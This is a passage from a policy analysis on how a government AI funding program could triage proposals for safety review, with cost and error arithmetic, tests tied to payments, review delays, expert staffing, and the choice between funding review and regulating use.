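Suppose a government receives 1,000 AI proposals, of which 10 are dangerous. The form flags 80 percent of the dangerous proposals and 10 percent of the harmless ones. That makes eight dangerous proposals and 99 harmless ones, 107 in all, so specialists would read about 13 proposals for each dangerous one.

Specialist review of the 107 files would cost little. At 80 hours per file, it would take 8,560 hours, or nearly a year's work for six people. Six specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1.5 million. In May 2026 the government announced the first $66 million from its AI Compute Access Fund for 44 projects (Government of Canada, *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, 2026), so a year of specialist review would cost about as much as the average award. Sending all 1,000 proposals to the specialists would take more than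 50 people.

Nobody knows how many proposals are dangerous, but the number has little effect on the workload because most of the work comes from false alarms. Out of 1,000 proposals, the form would flag about 101 if one were dangerous and 135 if 50 were.

A stricter form is less worthwhile than it seems. If it caught nine of the ten dangerous projects but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the harmless proposals, specialists would have to read 306 files. That is 199 more files, or more than ten people's work for a year, to catch one more dangerous project. The extra work might still be worth it if that project were the protein model. Officials could flag all biology projects automatically and use a looser standard for office software.

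The specialists will also make mistakes. Suppose they recognize six of the eight dangerous projects and wrongly object to ten of the 99 harmless ones. They will then object to 16 projects, and four dangerous ones will get through, two missed by the form and two by the specialists. These accuracy figures are invented, and the real ones may well be worse, since experts often disagree about strong proposals. The later tests and the right to stop exist largely to deal with the dangerous projects that get through.

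Deep inspections like METR's at Anthropic, which took about 27 person-weeks, have to be rare. Doing the same for all 107 flagged projects would take roughly 64 people working for a year, more than half of AISI's minimum technical staff. A lighter check would do for most applicants. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used 10 business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview.

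A random sample of 50 of the 893 proposals that passed the form would have only an 11 percent chance of including either of the two dangerous ones. But it would be a good test of whether applicants filled in the form correctly. If 5 percent of them gave wrong answers, the sample would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of those applicants.

### Making payments depend on tests

Officials can hold back a payment until a tumor-detection company passes a test, but this works only if failing would cost the company more than fixing the problem.

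Suppose the detector misses too many tumors in rural hospitals. Fixing it would cost the company $5 million, with $2 million going to new scans and retraining and $3 million lost in sales during a six-month delay. If officials hold back 10 percent of the $15 million contribution, as Canada's Agri-Food Trade Program did with its final claims, the company would lose less by giving up the $1.5 million and selling the detector as it is. If they hold back 40 percent, or $6 million, the company would lose less by fixing it.

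That calculation assumes a grant. If the contribution is repayable without interest, the company would have had to pay the $6 million back anyway. On the repayment schedule in the earlier example, about 31 percent of the money was a subsidy, so a company that could borrow elsewhere would lose only about $1.9 million. Officials would need a stronger condition, such as requiring the company to immediately repay everything it has received if it sells the system without passing. Withholding the $6 million would be enough of a threat to a startup that no bank will lend to, but such a startup may also be unable to wait a year for the money.

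The company should not see the test scans, because it could train on them, and it should not be able to retake the test until it passes by chance. A detector that truly finds 82 percent of tumors has about a 15 percent chance of reaching 85 percent on a set of 200 tumors. With five tries on different sets, it would pass at least once more than half the time. The agreement could allow one retest and then require evidence that the company had changed the system.

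For a general-purpose model, a tester would look for dangerous abilities and repeat the tests whenever the company switched to another base model. These tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but failing to find a dangerous ability may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for a general-purpose model than for the tumor detector, whose job is narrow and has known right answers.

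If testing were an eligible project cost, the government would pay part of it, and companies that test carefully would not be at a disadvantage to those that don't.

### Would a review take too long?

Companies already complain about delay, with good reason. Applicants to the Net Zero Accelerator spent an average of 407 hours on their applications, and the process took about 20 months. An extra review could lead some companies to withdraw, and the best ones would probably leave first because they have other sources of money.

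Triage keeps most applicants out of specialized review. If the 107 flagged companies each waited six weeks longer, the average delay across all 1,000 applicants would be four or five days. Spending 40 hours answering specialists' questions would add about 10 percent to the work of an average Net Zero Accelerator applicant. Most of the 20 months would remain even without a safety review, so speeding up the ordinary process would help companies far more than dropping the review.

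Slow approval also makes the review worse. A company that names its base model in January may have replaced it twice by the time officials sign 20 months later, so the specialists would have reviewed an outdated version of the project. It would be better to do the triage when the company first applies and the specialist review during due diligence, with a short check just before signing.

Reviewers should have a deadline, and officials must decide what happens if the reviewers miss it. If the project were approved automatically, companies would benefit from answering questions slowly, but automatic refusal would punish them for the government's lack of staff. The government could instead sign the agreement and withhold all payments until the review is finished. This delays the company less, though it makes a refusal more awkward.

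### Are there enough independent experts?

Canada would need an estimated six to ten full-time reviewers, plus testers. That is a small number even for a small country, but it would be difficult to find people with no stake in the result.

Governments can borrow experts who know the current methods from universities and companies for a year or two, without creating permanent posts. The 2026 strategy will pay for about 70 more research positions through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program, which would increase the number of experts available. But AI professors may have the same kind of ties to startups as the clean technology foundation's directors had, and a researcher on loan from a company will go back to it knowing its rivals' plans.

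Another US model is the federally funded research and development center, which a university or non-profit runs under a long-term contract with a government agency. The center can see the agency's sensitive data and companies' confidential data, and in return it cannot compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts. This deals with conflicts of interest much better than lending does. The centers can also pay more than the civil service. But a center gets most of its income from its sponsoring agency, so it may hesitate to tell that agency that its favorite project is unsafe. Building a center also takes years and steady funding, which is hard to justify for six reviewers.

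Canada could combine the two. A few permanent reviewers at the institute would make the decisions and keep the records, and borrowed experts would write opinions on particular proposals after declaring their interests. A country could also ask another for help. An AISI specialist has no stake in an Edmonton startup, although Canadian companies may not want to show their designs to a foreign government.

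### Fund freely and regulate use

Some people make a quite strong case for dropping the review and letting regulators deal with harmful products. Regulators see the finished system, while a funder's reviewers see only a plan. Regulators also cover every company, whereas with an extra safety review, a subsidized startup would face more checks than a privately funded rival selling the same product. Reviewers who dislike uncertainty may block the most useful projects. If specialists are scarce, putting them all in one good regulator may be better than spreading them across a dozen funding programs.

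This is mostly convincing for the tumor detector. A health regulator will want evidence before the company can sell a medical device, so a funder's reviewers would often repeat the regulator's work. Officials could instead require the company to collect that evidence early and make a payment depend on it.

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk uses of AI, including many medical devices and hiring tools, and separate duties for general-purpose models. But it generally does not apply to research and development before a system goes on the market or into use, which is the period a funder pays for. Still, a Canadian company that plans to sell in Europe will eventually have to document its data, its tests and how people oversee the system, and a funder could accept the same documents.

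In the US, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September, Reuters reported. Funders will still need their own reviews, because these six companies are not typical applicants for a regional AI grant, they hire the auditors themselves, and the accord is voluntary. The task force that carries it out has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*) and may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). However, a funder could use the auditors' findings when a startup builds on a model from one of the six.

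The case for regulating use is weakest for harms that happen before any regulator gets involved. Once the protein startup has published its model's weights, a later rule on how people may use them will not stop someone who wants to make a weapon. Canada also has no equivalent of the EU law that would cover the general-purpose assistant. The bill containing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025. For now, a funding agreement may be the only document in which such a company promises the Canadian government anything specific about safety.

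Officials could have the specialists spend less time on products that a regulator must approve before anyone uses them, such as the tumor detector. For these, the specialists would only check that the company is gathering the right evidence. If half of the 107 flagged proposals were like that and took 20 hours each instead of 80, the year's work would fall from 8,560 hours to about 5,350, and fewer than four people could do it. They would spend the rest of their time on projects that no regulator will review before use.
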